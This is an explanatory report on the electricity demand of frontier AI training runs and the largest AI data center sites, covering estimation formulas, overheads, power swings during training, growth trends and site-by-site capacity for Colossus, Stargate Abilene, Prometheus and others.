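# Power demand of frontier AI training runs and the largest announced clusters

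## How is the power demand of a training run measured?

Developers train an AI model by having a computer system work through a large body of data and adjust the model's internal numbers, its parameters, until the model predicts the data well. A training run is the continuous computation, lasting weeks or months, that produces one model. Frontier models are those trained with the most computation in their time; Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute, usually counts a model as frontier if its training computation was among the ten largest when it was released. *Scaling Intelligence* (2025), a white paper by the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI) and Epoch AI, put the power demand of frontier runs at roughly 100 to 150 megawatts (MW) each in mid-2025, after it had about doubled every year. According to *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), computing systems of that size use as much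 power as a medium-sized city. A figure in megawatts may refer to what one run draws, what a site can draw today, or what a company has announced.

These runs need many chips because they involve so much arithmetic. Epoch AI estimates that Grok 3, which xAI released in February 2025, took 3.5 × 10²⁶ operations (FLOP) to train. The Nvidia H100, the chip that xAI used, performs at most about 2 × 10¹⁵ operations per second in the 8-bit format. At that speed, a single H100 would need about 5,600 years, and in practice it would need longer, since large runs typically reach only 30 to 50 percent of the rated speed. Developers therefore divide the work among a cluster of tens of thousands of connected chips. The chips have to run at the same time, because each one processes its own portion of the data and then combines its results with the others' before the next step can start. The electricity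 grid therefore has to supply the whole cluster as a single, very large load.

Power, in megawatts (MW), is the rate at which a run uses electricity, and energy, in megawatt-hours (MWh), is the total it uses over time. Epoch AI's database lists Grok 3 at 110 MW. If the run drew that much without interruption for about 120 days, it used 110 × 120 × 24 = 316,800 MWh, or roughly 0.32 terawatt-hours (TWh). Twice as many chips could in principle have finished in half the time, using double the power but the same energy. Power determines whether a site's substations and generators can support the run, while energy determines most of the electricity bill and the emissions.

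The 0.32 TWh figure is probably too high because it assumes a constant draw of 110 MW, which is an estimate of peak power. For Grok 4, xAI's next model, Epoch AI assumed that average draw during training was about three quarters of the peak. The same ratio would bring Grok 3 down to about 0.24 TWh. Epoch AI estimated Grok 4's energy use by multiplying 246 million H100-hours by 700 watts, then by 2.03 for other computing hardware, by 1.2 for cooling and electrical losses, and by three quarters for average draw, which gives about 0.31 TWh. Most of the uncertainty in that estimate comes from the chip-hours, which Epoch AI inferred from xAI's rather vague public statements.

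### From chip to facility

Developers rarely publish meter readings for a run, so outside estimates usually start with the chips' thermal design power (TDP) and add the power drawn by the equipment around them. A chip's TDP is the amount of heat that its cooling system must be able to remove, which is 700 watts for the H100. TDP is a reasonable proxy for the most power a chip can sustain under heavy load, though it is not a strict ceiling.

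Chips sit in servers, which also contain ordinary processors, memory, networking parts and fans. Nvidia's specifications give 10.2 kilowatts for the DGX H100, a server with eight H100s, or 1,275 watts per chip. That is 1.82 times the rating of the chip alone. Outside the servers, a cluster needs network switches and management computers; adding these gives the IT power. Cooling, lighting and losses in electrical equipment bring the total to facility power. Epoch AI's *Methodology* for its data center database expresses the last two steps as follows:

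IT power = chip quantity × server power per chip × 1.14

Facility power = IT power × peak PUE

Epoch AI applies the factor of 1.14 to all chip types, including those in H100 clusters, although the factor comes from expert consultation and the reference design for a newer Nvidia system, the GB200 NVL72.

Power usage effectiveness (PUE) is ordinarily the energy a facility consumes over some period divided by the energy its computing equipment consumes, so a perfect facility would score 1. Peak PUE instead divides the facility's power capacity by that of its computing equipment. It tends to be somewhat higher than ordinary PUE because designers must allow for the extra cooling needed on hot days. Google reported an average PUE of 1.09 for 2025, but Epoch AI assumes a peak PUE of 1.2 for the largest cloud operators, such as Google and Amazon, and 1.4 for others, unless it has better evidence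 about a site.

For 100,000 H100s, the calculation runs like this:

| Level | Calculation | Watts per H100 | Total for 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | TDP | 700 | 70 MW |
| Servers | 10.2 kW ÷ 8 | 1,275 | 127.5 MW |
| IT power | × 1.14 | 1,454 | 145 MW |
| Facility power, peak PUE 1.2 | × 1.2 | 1,744 | 174 MW |
| Facility power, peak PUE 1.4 | × 1.4 | 2,035 | 203 MW |

Meta's planning figures provide a check on the IT power step. *Provisioning to Runtime Optimization of a 100 MW-Scale AI Cluster* (Ardestani, Piga et al., 2026) calculates that a 150 MW budget at one of the company's sites would support about 108,000 H100s, or 1,389 watts per chip. This is about 4 percent below the 1,454 watts in the table. The budget appears to cover only computing equipment, since the site has 60 main switchboards and Meta has historically assigned 2.5 MW of IT load to each. There is no comparable check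 here for the cooling step, where using a multiplier of 1.4 instead of 1.2 raises the estimate by almost 30 MW.

Epoch AI estimates that about 40 percent of a site's power reaches its graphics processing units (GPUs), the type of chip that includes the H100. This estimate is for GB200 systems at full load. Epoch AI multiplies a server overhead of 1.53 by 1.14 for equipment between the servers and by a peak PUE of 1.4, which gives 2.44 watts at the facility for every watt the GPUs use. Other parts of the servers take around 22 percent of the site's power, equipment between the servers 9 percent, and cooling and other facility loads the remaining 29 percent. With the DGX H100's higher server overhead and the same peak PUE, the GPUs' share drops to about 34 percent.

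### Why the published figures for one model differ

xAI trained Grok 3 at Colossus, its data center in Memphis, Tennessee. EPRI reports that the run used at least 100,000 H100s and gives the site a peak capacity of around 150 MW at that stage. Epoch AI's 110 MW is considerably lower, and the 174 to 203 MW in the table is higher than both.

Much of the disagreement comes from the method. The model database uses a shorter formula, which Epoch AI's *Estimation* guide sets out:

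Training power draw = PUE × server overhead × power per chip × number of chips

The formula again uses a server overhead of 1.82, but it has no separate factor for equipment between servers. For a model published in 2025, it uses a PUE of 1.08, which Epoch AI derived from Google's efficiency disclosures. Despite the name, the result is an estimate of peak power, not a measurement of what the run drew. For 100,000 H100s, the estimate is 138 MW.

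The 138 MW estimate is still 28 MW above the database entry of 110 MW. At the database formula's 1,376 watts per chip, 110 MW corresponds to about 80,000 chips, so the entry most likely assumes fewer chips than the full cluster contains. The remaining 12 MW, between 138 and 150 MW, arises because EPRI allows around 1,500 watts per H100 in a large cluster, more than the formula does.

EPRI's white paper defines peak demand to include cooling, yet 1,500 watts is only 3 percent more than the IT power in the table, which would leave very little for cooling and losses. Either the equipment at Colossus needs less power than Nvidia's server rating implies, or the 150 MW does not cover the whole facility. The first possibility has some support. Lockwood, in online notes on the cluster, describes standard eight-GPU boards, which makes the DGX H100 a sensible comparison. But Lockwood also reports that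 the servers from one of the two suppliers are mostly liquid-cooled, and such servers need less fan power than the air-cooled DGX.

The discrepancy is smaller for GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023. The database gives 19 MW and the white paper gives 22 MW. A difference in PUE could explain this gap without a different number of chips. The database formula implies a PUE of about 1.10 for that year, and a value near 1.27 would raise the estimate to 22 MW.

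Conventions vary even within one organization. A third set, Epoch AI's *Estimation* guide for GPU clusters, combines the 1.82 server overhead with the average PUE for AI data centers, which was 1.14 in 2023. By this method, 100,000 H100s would need 145 MW. Estimates for the same nominal cluster can therefore range from 138 to 203 MW, depending on which overheads an analyst includes. Comparisons between models are much more reliable within a single database than across sources.

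### Capacity and actual draw

All of these formulas estimate the most power the equipment could require, but actual draw is usually lower. EPRI cites an estimate that AI servers use around 70 percent of their rated capacity on average, close to the 75 percent that Epoch AI assumes for training.

Meta's measurements and planning data show where some of the difference comes from. Ardestani and colleagues describe a 150 MW site with about 83,000 GB200 GPUs, in racks of 36. If every component in a rack ran at its maximum, the rack would need 72.1 kilowatts. Adjusting for how heavily each component is used lowers this to 56.0 kilowatts. Meta provides even less, 49.2 kilowatts or 68 percent of the theoretical maximum, because the components are unlikely to peak at the same moment.

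Operators also limit the chips' power on purpose. A GB200 GPU can take up to 1,200 watts, but Meta projected that limiting it to 1,000 watts would save nearly 17 percent of its power and reduce its performance by only 5 percent. When a site's power supply is fixed, it makes sense to install more chips and run each one slightly slower. Meta planned for 960 watts per GPU and raised the limit to 1,020 watts after testing the installed racks. An outside analyst who multiplied the number of chips by their full rating would overstate the GPUs' power at this site by about 18 percent.

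Other gaps have less to do with the chips. Cooling demand rises in summer and falls in winter. Rack layout also matters. Some switchboards at the Meta site operate close to their limits while others have spare capacity, and Ardestani and colleagues estimate that this imbalance leaves 5 to 10 percent of the available power unused.

### Power swings during training

The power drawn by a training run can also rise and fall sharply within seconds, which averages hide. *Power Stabilization for AI Training Datacenters* (Choukse, Warrier and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Microsoft, OpenAI and Nvidia, attributes these swings to the way the GPUs coordinate. In each step of training, every GPU first computes on its own portion of the data, drawing close to its TDP. The GPUs then exchange and combine their results so that every copy of the model gets the same update. During this exchange the arithmetic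 units do little work, and power can fall almost to the idle level. No GPU can begin the next step until the exchange is complete, so thousands of them slow down and speed up together. Power also falls and recovers, though less often, when the system saves a backup copy of the model. The swings occur from about one second to tens of seconds apart, depending on the job.

For an H100, the drop is around 80 percent and takes milliseconds, according to *EasyRider* (2026), a proposal for a new type of rack power supply. *A Pre-Dispatch Resonance Safety Criterion for AI Training Clusters* (2026) calculates that if every chip fell from 700 watts to an idle 100 watts in unison, and power supplies were 90 percent efficient, demand on the grid would drop by 667 watts per chip, or 66.7 MW for 100,000 chips. Developers can soften the dips by overlapping communication with computation, although Choukse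 and colleagues note that most such workloads still have a substantial synchronization period at the end of each step. Inference, which means running a finished model to answer requests, does not produce similar patterns, according to Uptime Institute's *Handling AI power fluctuations at the root cause* (2026).

Swings of this size are difficult for a grid because supply and demand must stay in balance. According to Nvidia, power plants can take from one to 90 minutes to respond to a sudden increase in demand. The frequency of the swings also matters. In the production data that Choukse and colleagues analyzed, the fluctuations were concentrated between 0.2 and 3 cycles per second, a range that includes natural frequencies of long transmission lines and neighboring generators. A load that pulses at one of those frequencies can amplify an oscillation. Choukse and colleagues cite an event in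 January 2019, when an unstable generating unit in Florida drove an oscillation with a force of about 200 MW, which ended only after operators took the unit out of service. The event caused no serious disruption, but they warn that large training jobs could produce bigger swings.

Operators can flatten the load in several ways, which differ in how much electricity they use. One is to give GPUs dummy calculations whenever real work pauses. Meta's version can add nearly 800 watts per GB200 GPU; in a test on a region-scale cluster, it eliminated the power pulses from training with less than a 3 percent effect on performance. GB200 chips also have a built-in setting that keeps their power above a chosen floor. When Choukse and colleagues simulated a floor at 90 percent of TDP, energy use rose by 10.5 percent. Batteries and other storage avoid this waste by charging during the dips and discharging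 during the peaks, and R&D World reports that xAI uses Tesla's Megapack batteries this way at Colossus. A cluster that fills its pauses with dummy work will therefore run closer to its peak than the three-quarters usually assumed in energy estimates, while one that relies on batteries can present a steady load to the grid without much change in its average.

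## How fast is the power draw of the largest training runs growing, and why?

The power needed for the largest training runs has roughly doubled every year for more than a decade. Epoch AI estimates growth of 2.1 times per year (90 percent confidence interval 1.9 to 2.2), or a doubling about every 11 months. Its database had 211 models with both a publication date and a power estimate. Epoch AI used the 45 of these that were released from 2010 onward and were frontier models, meaning they ranked in the top ten by training compute (total operations) at release. It then fitted a straight line to the logarithm of their power against time, which assumes that power grows by a constant factor each year.

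The growth rate changes little with the number of models that count as frontier:

| Models included | Number of models | Growth per year | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top 5 | 29 | 2.2x | 1.9–2.4 |
| Top 10 | 45 | 2.0x | 1.7–2.4 |
| Top 20 | 79 | 2.1x | 1.9–2.4 |
| All notable models | 175 | 1.8x | 1.6–2.1 |

The top-10 row uses the same definition and the same number of models as the headline estimate, but its growth rate is slightly lower and its interval is wider. Epoch AI does not explain the difference. The two estimates are compatible, but the wider interval includes growth rates that lead to very different power demand. Over five years, power would grow 14-fold at 1.7x per year and 80-fold at 2.4x per year.

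EPRI's white paper uses a slightly higher historical growth rate of 2.2x, which comes from a regression on the top five models. The paper shifts the regression line upward to approximate the largest run at any time instead of the average of the leading group. Even after this shift, the line reaches only about 80 MW at the start of 2025, so Grok 3 was well above trend. The paper presents 2.2x as the growth rate from 2018 to 2025, although the regression includes models from as early as 2012.

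Disagreements about cooling and server overheads matter much less for estimates of the growth rate than for estimates of a single cluster's power draw. If a formula understates every run's power draw by 30 percent, the trend line is too low but the growth rate is the same. Missing models are a more serious problem, because the confidence interval reflects only the scatter of the known models around the line and doesn't account for large runs that developers have not described.

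### A record that rises in jumps

The smooth trend also hides how unevenly the record has moved. These are Epoch AI's estimates for four well-known runs:

| Model | Developer | Release | Estimated power |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | OpenAI | May 2020 | 4.8 MW |
| GPT-4 | OpenAI | March 2023 | 19 MW |
| Llama 3.1 405B | Meta | July 2024 | 22 MW |
| Grok 3 | xAI | February 2025 | 110 MW |

The power draw of the largest training runs grew about 1.9x per year from GPT-3 to Grok 3. Measured from GPT-4 to Grok 3, growth was about 2.5x per year, or 2.7x using EPRI's figures of 22 MW for GPT-4 and 150 MW for Grok 3. GPT-3's power draw remained the highest for almost three years. Llama 3.1 405B later drew only 16 percent more power than GPT-4, and seven months after that, Grok 3 drew five times as much as Llama.

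The apparent acceleration since GPT-4 depends on a single cluster, the one used to train Grok 3. Without Grok 3, the largest run in the table would be Llama 4 Behemoth, which Meta previewed in April 2025, at 43 MW, and growth since GPT-4 would have been about 1.5x per year. The fit to 45 models is a better guide than a comparison of any two, and it gives no strong reason to think that growth has sped up.

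### Why power grows more slowly than compute

Developers use more power because they train with more compute, which they do because it has reliably produced better models. Researchers describe this relationship with scaling laws. EPRI describes compute growth as the fundamental driver of power demand. Training compute has grown by about 4x per year, roughly twice as fast as power. Power has grown more slowly because chips do more operations per unit of energy and runs last longer.

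The compute in a run equals its power, multiplied by the number of operations per unit of energy, multiplied by its length. Rearranging this gives the white paper's formula:

Power growth = compute growth ÷ (duration growth × efficiency growth)

Compute has grown 4x per year, training duration 1.26x and energy efficiency 1.4x, which implies that power draw grows 4 ÷ (1.26 × 1.4) = 2.27x per year. This is close to the measured 2.1x, but it is not an independent check because the figures for compute, duration and power all come from Epoch AI's model database. The inputs also cover different models and periods. The 4x rate is for frontier models since 2018, while the 1.26x rate is for all notable models since 2010. Using EPRI's figure for duration growth in frontier runs alone, about 1.5x per year, lowers the result to 1.9x. Keeping the original duration figure but using a slower estimate of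 efficiency growth, also 1.26x, raises it to 2.5x.

**Compute.** The 4x figure comes from Epoch AI's analysis of models released up to May 2024, which found that frontier training compute had grown 4.2x per year since about 2018, with a 90 percent interval of 3.6 to 4.9. Growth was faster before then, possibly because early deep learning experiments were small compared with the available hardware, so researchers could scale up quickly until they needed large dedicated clusters. The 4.2x estimate excludes AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero, two game-playing systems that used most of their compute to simulate games. Including them lowers growth since 2018 to 3.3x per year. For the largest language models since mid-2020, Epoch AI found growth of about 5x per year, with an interval of 3.1 to 7.3.

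As a check, Epoch AI extrapolated training compute from GPT-3 to the release date of GPT-4. Growth of 4x per year would give 1 × 10²⁵ operations, and 5x would give 3 × 10²⁵. Epoch AI separately estimates that GPT-4 used about 2 × 10²⁵.

**Duration.** Epoch AI found that training time grew 1.4x per year across 38 leading language models since 2020, a rate between the two in the white paper. GPT-4 reportedly trained for 90 to 100 days and Grok 3 for perhaps 120.

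Training runs cannot keep lengthening at this rate for long. Chips and algorithms improve during a run, so a competitor who starts later with better ones can finish at the same time with a better model. Epoch AI estimates that runs longer than about nine months are not worthwhile, and that frontier runs will reach that length around 2027, though plausible dates range from 2025 to 2029. If durations stopped growing while compute kept growing 4x a year and efficiency 1.4x, the growth in power draw would increase to almost 2.9x a year.

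EPRI cites two estimates of how quickly AI hardware is becoming more efficient. A study of 47 GPUs from 2010 to 2023 found that operations per watt improved by 26 percent per year. A smaller sample of nine widely used AI chips since 2019 shows an improvement of 40 percent per year, with an interval of 30 to 60 percent. The larger sample is more statistically reliable, but the smaller one is probably closer to what frontier developers buy. Nvidia's recent chips fit the lower rate. The B200 is rated at 1,000 watts, compared with 700 for the H100, and performs a little more than twice as many operations per second. That makes it around 60 percent more efficient, or about 27 percent per year over the two years between them.

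Efficiency gains outside the chips have been small. EPRI found no clear trend in utilization, the share of a chip's rated speed that a run achieves. Better cooling and power conversion improved the efficiency of leading clusters by less than 5 percent per year, according to *Trends in AI Supercomputers*.

Chips can also do more operations per watt at lower precision, meaning with fewer bits per number. Training has moved from 32-bit to 16-bit numbers and partly to 8-bit ones. The Chinese developer DeepSeek, for example, used a mix of 8-bit and 16-bit arithmetic for its V3 model. In theory, going from 16 to 8 bits doubles a chip's speed for the same power. The gain may be smaller in practice, because coarser rounding can make training less effective and developers may not be able to keep the faster chips as busy.

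In a separate breakdown, Epoch AI counts lower precision as its own factor. Over ten years, it attributes a 12-fold reduction in power relative to compute to better hardware, an 8-fold reduction to lower precision and a 4-fold reduction to longer runs. Together these make a 384-fold reduction, or about 1.8x per year, nearly the same as the white paper's 1.26 × 1.4 = 1.76. The individual contributions differ more. Run duration grows by only 15 percent per year, compared with 26 percent in the white paper, while hardware and precision together improve by 58 percent per year instead of 40. The total saving is therefore better established than the contribution of each factor.

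### The factors affect one another

The white paper notes that the three factors in its formula are not independent. Duration is part of compute. If runs stop getting longer, a developer can accept slower growth in compute or build a larger cluster to stay on the 4x trend, and only the larger cluster would raise power growth. Efficiency can also affect compute. A developer with a fixed power supply who receives chips twice as efficient may well train with twice as much compute and save no power. The same applies to 8-bit training.

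EPRI defends the formula mainly by arguing that compute growth has been stable through large changes in the industry. There may also be technical limits on how fast compute growth can speed up, since a bigger run needs more data and preliminary experiments as well as more chips. This makes 4x a reasonable starting point. Describing past growth with the formula doesn't depend on this argument, because the formula is close to an accounting identity. Whether the factors are independent matters when someone changes one and holds the others fixed, as in the 2.9x calculation above, and such results deserve much less confidence than the historical trend.

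### Evidence from the clusters themselves

Another measure of the trend is the power capacity of leading AI supercomputers. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* finds that it grew 2.0x per year, with a 90 percent interval of 1.6 to 2.2, across 57 systems that ranked among the ten fastest in the world when they began operating, between 2019 and March 2025. Epoch AI's page for the dataset, which uses 60 systems, gives 1.9x, with an interval of 1.7 to 2.1.

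This approach avoids working out how many chips a particular run used. It uses figures reported by the owners where they exist, and otherwise a formula similar to the one for training runs. Where both exist, the reported and calculated values agree closely, with a correlation of 0.98. But the dataset covers only 10 to 20 percent of the world's AI supercomputer capacity and about half of the systems behind the 25 largest training runs. It also includes government machines built mainly for science. The computing performance of company-owned systems grew by 2.7x per year, compared with 1.9x for public ones, so power at the clusters that train frontier models may have grown a little faster than the combined figure.

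In the dataset, power draw grew both because leading systems used more chips and because each chip drew more power. The number of chips grew by 1.6x per year, so if total power grew by 2.0x per year, power per chip rose by about 1.25x per year. In January 2019, the leading system was Summit, at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee, with 27,648 chips and 13 MW, or 470 watts per chip including overheads. In March 2025, Colossus had 200,000 chips and about 300 MW, or 1,500 watts per chip. Over those six years, the number of chips rose about sevenfold and power per chip about threefold.

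That is noticeably faster than the "few percent per year" that Epoch AI gives for power per GPU in its analysis of training runs, probably because the leading systems are the first to use the newest, highest-power chips. On either measure, most of the growth in power draw still comes from using more chips.

The estimated growth rate depends heavily on the choice of endpoints. Power rose 23-fold from Summit to Colossus, or about 1.7x per year, well below the fitted rate because Summit was unusually large for its time.

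### Has the trend continued since Grok 3?

The evidence for both trends effectively ends in April 2025 with Llama 4 Behemoth, the last frontier model in Epoch AI's power table. Later entries are much smaller, such as Apertus 70B, a Swiss model from September 2025, at 5.5 MW. Poleg's *Frontier training power draw*, which tracks the record in the same database, still put it at just over 100 MW in August 2026. If the record had grown 2.1x per year since Grok 3, it would have been about 330 MW by then.

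This is more likely a gap in the data than a halt in growth. The power table omits Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025, even though Epoch AI lists it as the largest known training run, at about 5 × 10²⁶ operations. Epoch AI estimates that Grok 4 took 246 million H100-hours to train, but its power draw depends on how many chips ran at once. A run on 100,000 H100s would have taken about 103 days and drawn roughly 170 MW at peak, while a run on 200,000 would have taken about 51 days and drawn roughly 340 MW. xAI was doubling Colossus to 200,000 chips around that time, and EPRI notes that it is unclear how many were running when Grok 4 trained. Both power figures use the overheads in Epoch AI's energy estimate and include more overhead than the 110 MW for Grok 3, so the increase between the two models is smaller than it seems.

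Even less information is available for Grok 5. R&D World reported a rumor that xAI trained it on more than 200,000 Nvidia GPUs drawing about 1 GW. That would be 5 kW per GPU if the count were close to 200,000, whereas Epoch AI's overheads for GB200 systems imply about 3 kW. The rumor may have combined the GPU count for one run with the power of a whole site. TweakTown's *Elon Musk* is similarly ambiguous. It relays Musk's claim that more than 230,000 GPUs were training Grok at the first Colossus, which is a count for the cluster and not necessarily for one run. A run's power draw can't be inferred from site capacity either. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* put that site at 946 MW of IT power in August 2026, but Anthropic, the coding company Cursor and xAI's successor, SpaceXAI, all use the site's chips.

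The other leading developers are no more forthcoming:

- **OpenAI.** The power table has no entry for GPT-4.5 or GPT-5. EPRI's compute estimate for GPT-4.5, around 2 × 10²⁶ operations, rests largely on OpenAI's remark that the model was a "new order of magnitude".
- **Anthropic.** The table contains no Claude model. Epoch AI had to infer the compute for Claude 3 Opus from its benchmark scores, a method that reveals neither the number of chips nor the length of the run.
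- **Google.** The table's last Gemini model is 1.0 Ultra, from December 2023, at 18 MW.

A newer flagship model does not always mean a larger training run, so these gaps should not be filled by assuming steady growth. Epoch AI concluded that GPT-5's final training run used less compute than GPT-4.5's. Earlier GPT models had each used roughly 100 times as much compute as the one before, and on that pattern GPT-5 would have needed about 10²⁷ operations for its initial training, according to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*. Including experiments, OpenAI probably used more compute on GPT-5 overall, so its total electricity use could have risen while the power draw of its largest run fell. Epoch AI expected GPT-6 to use more training compute than GPT-4.5.

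Training compute offers some indirect evidence about power growth in 2026. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated on November 5, 2026, still reports that the compute used to train frontier language models has grown 5x per year since 2020. If that rate held through 2026 while training duration and energy efficiency each increased by 1.4x, power would have grown by about 2.6x per year. But the page does not list the recent models used to estimate the trend. It reports total growth of about 10,000x since 2020, which would take 5.7 years at 5x per year, so the estimate may include few or no models from 2026.

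The supply of chips is growing more slowly. According to the same page, the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown by about 2.5x per year since 2024. Leading developers can outpace that for a while by taking a larger share of the world's chips. Epoch AI found that OpenAI and Anthropic were doing so and expected them to continue through 2026. Once their share is large, their compute can grow only about as fast as total chip production, unless the industry builds chips and data centers faster.

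## How much power can the largest AI sites draw, and how much is planned?

Outsiders know much more about AI sites than about training runs, because developers can keep the size of a run private but can't easily hide a data center that needs as much power as a city. In late November 2026, the largest known AI site was Colossus 2 in Memphis, with an estimated 1,246 MW of IT power, which excludes cooling. For comparison, the city of San Diego draws about 800 MW on average.

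| Site | Operating IT power | Projected IT power | Announced figure | Expected completion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2 | 1,246 MW | 1,531 MW | Nearly 2 GW (all xAI sites) | February 2027 |
| Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle | 1,037 MW | 1,925 MW | 2.2 GW | March 2028 |
| Stargate Abilene | 824 MW | 824 MW | 1.2 GW | November 2026 |
| Prometheus | 676 MW | 1,022 MW | 1 GW | July 2028 |
| Microsoft Fairwater Wisconsin | 369 MW | 2,263 MW | 1.48 GW (grid operator's plan) | May 2028 |
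| Colossus 1 | 340 MW | 340 MW | Over 300 MW | Complete |
| Hyperion | 0 MW | 2,064 MW | 2 to 5 GW | December 2029 |

The operating and projected figures are Epoch AI's estimates. Most of the announced figures appear to include cooling, so they should be higher than the same site's IT power.

The ranking of the largest AI sites changed during November. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026), updated on November 6, put New Carlisle first with 1,037 MW, ahead of Colossus 2 with 946 MW and Abilene with 824 MW. A later Epoch AI list puts Colossus 2 at 1,246 MW and Prometheus at 676 MW, a level Epoch AI did not expect Prometheus to reach before November 30. Epoch AI does not explain the extra 300 MW at Colossus 2, but it is about half of what the site's third building was due to add in February 2027, so part of that building may have opened early.

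### How outsiders estimate a site's capacity

Nearly all the electricity that chips use turns into heat, so the cooling equipment outside a data center is a good guide to the power of the hardware inside. Epoch AI counts the cooling units in satellite images and estimates the capacity of each from its type, its floor space, and the number and diameter of its fans, using a model fitted to the specifications of hundreds of products. It then calculates:

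IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

The overhead accounts for heat from other sources, such as power supplies and lighting. For a Google building in Omaha, the model gave a cooling capacity of 210.5 MW, almost exactly what the water flow in a permit document implied. The specifications suggest the model could be wrong by a factor of two in either direction, but its results were between 77 and 118 percent of the other estimates Epoch AI had for comparison.

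The method depends on identifying the cooling equipment correctly. Epoch AI once mistook air-cooled condensers at Fairwater Wisconsin for cooling towers and estimated 1.5 GW, which is unrealistic for a building of that size. Amazon's standard buildings have no obvious cooling equipment outside, so the estimate for New Carlisle relies more on other evidence.

One such source is the air quality permit that backup diesel generators need. The generators' combined capacity often matches the site's peak demand, although this is becoming less true of the largest sites. Chip counts are a more reliable guide than cooling equipment, but companies seldom disclose them. Epoch AI expects 80 percent of its IT power estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. For New Carlisle, that means roughly 740 to 1,450 MW. Both of the November figures for Colossus 2 fall within that range, so the ranking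 of the top two is uncertain.

Opening dates are estimates too. Epoch AI assumes by default that a building starts operating 150 days after its roof is complete, or later if cooling or power equipment is still missing.

Epoch AI estimated the Abilene campus's power from six sources, including substations, cooling units, gas turbines and chip counts. These gave between 139 and 190 MW of facility power per building, and Epoch AI settled on 147 MW. For all eight buildings, that comes to 1.18 GW, close to the announced 1.2 GW. The lowest and highest estimates would have given totals of 1.11 and 1.52 GW.

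Oracle, which owns the chips at Abilene, said on a September 10, 2026 earnings call that it had delivered six of the eight buildings, with 618 MW, or 75 percent of the total. That is 103 MW of IT power per building. Dividing the peak facility power of 147 MW per building by 103 MW gives a peak power usage effectiveness (PUE) of 1.43, close to the 1.4 that Epoch AI normally assumes for a site of this type.

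### Colossus 1 and 2

xAI built Colossus 1 in a former Electrolux factory in Memphis and filled it with 100,000 H100s in 122 days, according to Measured AI's *xAI's Colossus Cluster*. The factory's existing electrical service was only 8 MW. Infrastructure Research's *The Factory That Changed Everything* lists 35 gas turbines on site in August 2024, for backup and supplemental power. The Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), the federally owned utility that supplies the region, approved 150 MW of grid service that November and another 150 MW in February 2026.

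xAI's Colossus 1 site reached 340 MW of IT power in July 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Colossus 1* (2026). It fell to 268 MW for part of that autumn while xAI replaced air-cooled chillers with cooling towers. At full load, the computing hardware alone would need more than the 300 MW that TVA approved, so the site would have to get the rest elsewhere or run below capacity.

Colossus 2 grew much faster. Crews began clearing land in February 2025, and the site had 239 MW by October, 490 MW by April 2026 and 946 MW by June. Epoch AI based these figures largely on the filing for SpaceX's stock offering. The filing lists batches of chips needing 210, 220 and over 400 MW of "compute power", which Epoch AI takes to mean server power. Epoch AI multiplied the 830 MW total by 1.14, its usual factor for equipment between the servers, to get 946 MW. The cooling equipment visible in June could support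 about 850 MW and the power supply about 900 MW, so the filing's figures were plausible.

Most of the power has come from gas turbines in Southaven, Mississippi, just across the state line. Epoch AI suggests xAI may have chosen the location to get approval faster. In April 2026 the civil rights organization NAACP and two environmental law groups sued, alleging that xAI was running turbines without permits. The groups believed there were 33. Mississippi's environmental regulator then confirmed 46, and Cleanview, which tracks energy and data center projects, counted 59 in satellite images from mid-May. When the NAACP asked for an emergency injunction, xAI responded that its data centers "cannot currently function" without the turbines.

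A permanent 1.2 GW gas plant with 41 turbines is under construction, and xAI says the plant received its air permit in March 2026. The company has also installed a large battery. Canary Media's *xAI has quietly built a massive battery at its Memphis data center* reports that a satellite image from July shows 720 Tesla Megapacks.

On November 29, 2026, Elon Musk announced that SpaceX was connecting Colossus 2 to TVA's grid at 500 kilovolts. His post, quoted in Faisal's *SpaceX's Colossus 2 Is Plugging Into the TVA Grid* (2026), said the link would provide "almost a gigawatt of additional power". Peak demand for all of Memphis is around 2 GW. According to Voltgrid News' *SpaceX Colossus 2* (2026), TVA had given no megawatt figure, date or line for the connection, and its last documented approval was for more than 100 MW. Two days after Musk's announcement, Focal News' *Musk's Colossus 2 AI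 Data Center Now Drawing Power From TVA Grid* (2026) reported that the connection was live and that TVA had pledged to keep power reliable and affordable for its customers, but so far only Musk has given the gigawatt figure.

If the link delivers that much, it and the permanent gas plant would together supply about 2.2 GW. That is just enough for the projected 1,531 MW of IT power, which would need 2.1 GW at a peak PUE of 1.4. It also fits xAI's target of nearly 2 GW of total computing capacity, which the company would reach with a new building in Southaven, according to Converge Digest's *xAI Commits $20B to 2 GW AI Data Center in Mississippi*.

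### Stargate Abilene

Abilene, in Texas, is the first site of Stargate, OpenAI's data center program with partners including Oracle and SoftBank. The developer Crusoe started clearing land in mid-2024. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* (2026) dates the first building's opening to September 2025, the second's to December and the next two to around May 2026. Oracle confirmed the fifth and sixth on its earnings call. Epoch AI assumed that the last two, which account for 206 of the site's 824 MW, would open around November 1, because Building 8 looked about as far along in March as Building 3 had seven months before it opened.

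The site is powered by on-site gas turbines and the grid, with some of the grid power coming from local wind farms. According to Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate*, OpenAI had planned to expand the site to 2.1 GW but later decided to put the extra capacity elsewhere, and Microsoft took over the adjacent 900 MW site. Lockwood's *AI datacenters* describes the same deal as six undeveloped buildings with 700 MW. The 900 MW figure matches the original plan, since adding it to the site's 1.2 GW gives 2.1 GW. The 700 MW figure may include only IT power.

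### Prometheus and Hyperion

Meta's Prometheus site in New Albany, Ohio, began as a conventional data center in 2017, and Meta repurposed it in early 2025, according to GlobeSt's *A New Map Tracks the Race to Build Massive AI Data Centers* (2026). To add capacity quickly, Meta combined ordinary buildings with leased space and weatherproof tents. The site had 76 MW of IT power in October 2025, 368 MW in January 2026 and 471 MW in August, according to Epoch AI's *Meta Prometheus* (2026).

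Since January, power supply has limited the site more than construction has. The tents depend on new gas plants beside them, and many tents stood finished for months without electricity. An infrared drone video from August 31 showed heat from four of the six tents at the southern plant, while turbines with 69 percent of that plant's capacity were running. Epoch AI expected this plant and a second one in the north to be fully operational by November 30, which would bring the site to 676 MW. The late-November list gives the same number, so it may repeat the forecast. A third gas plant, due in 2028, would power the last tents.

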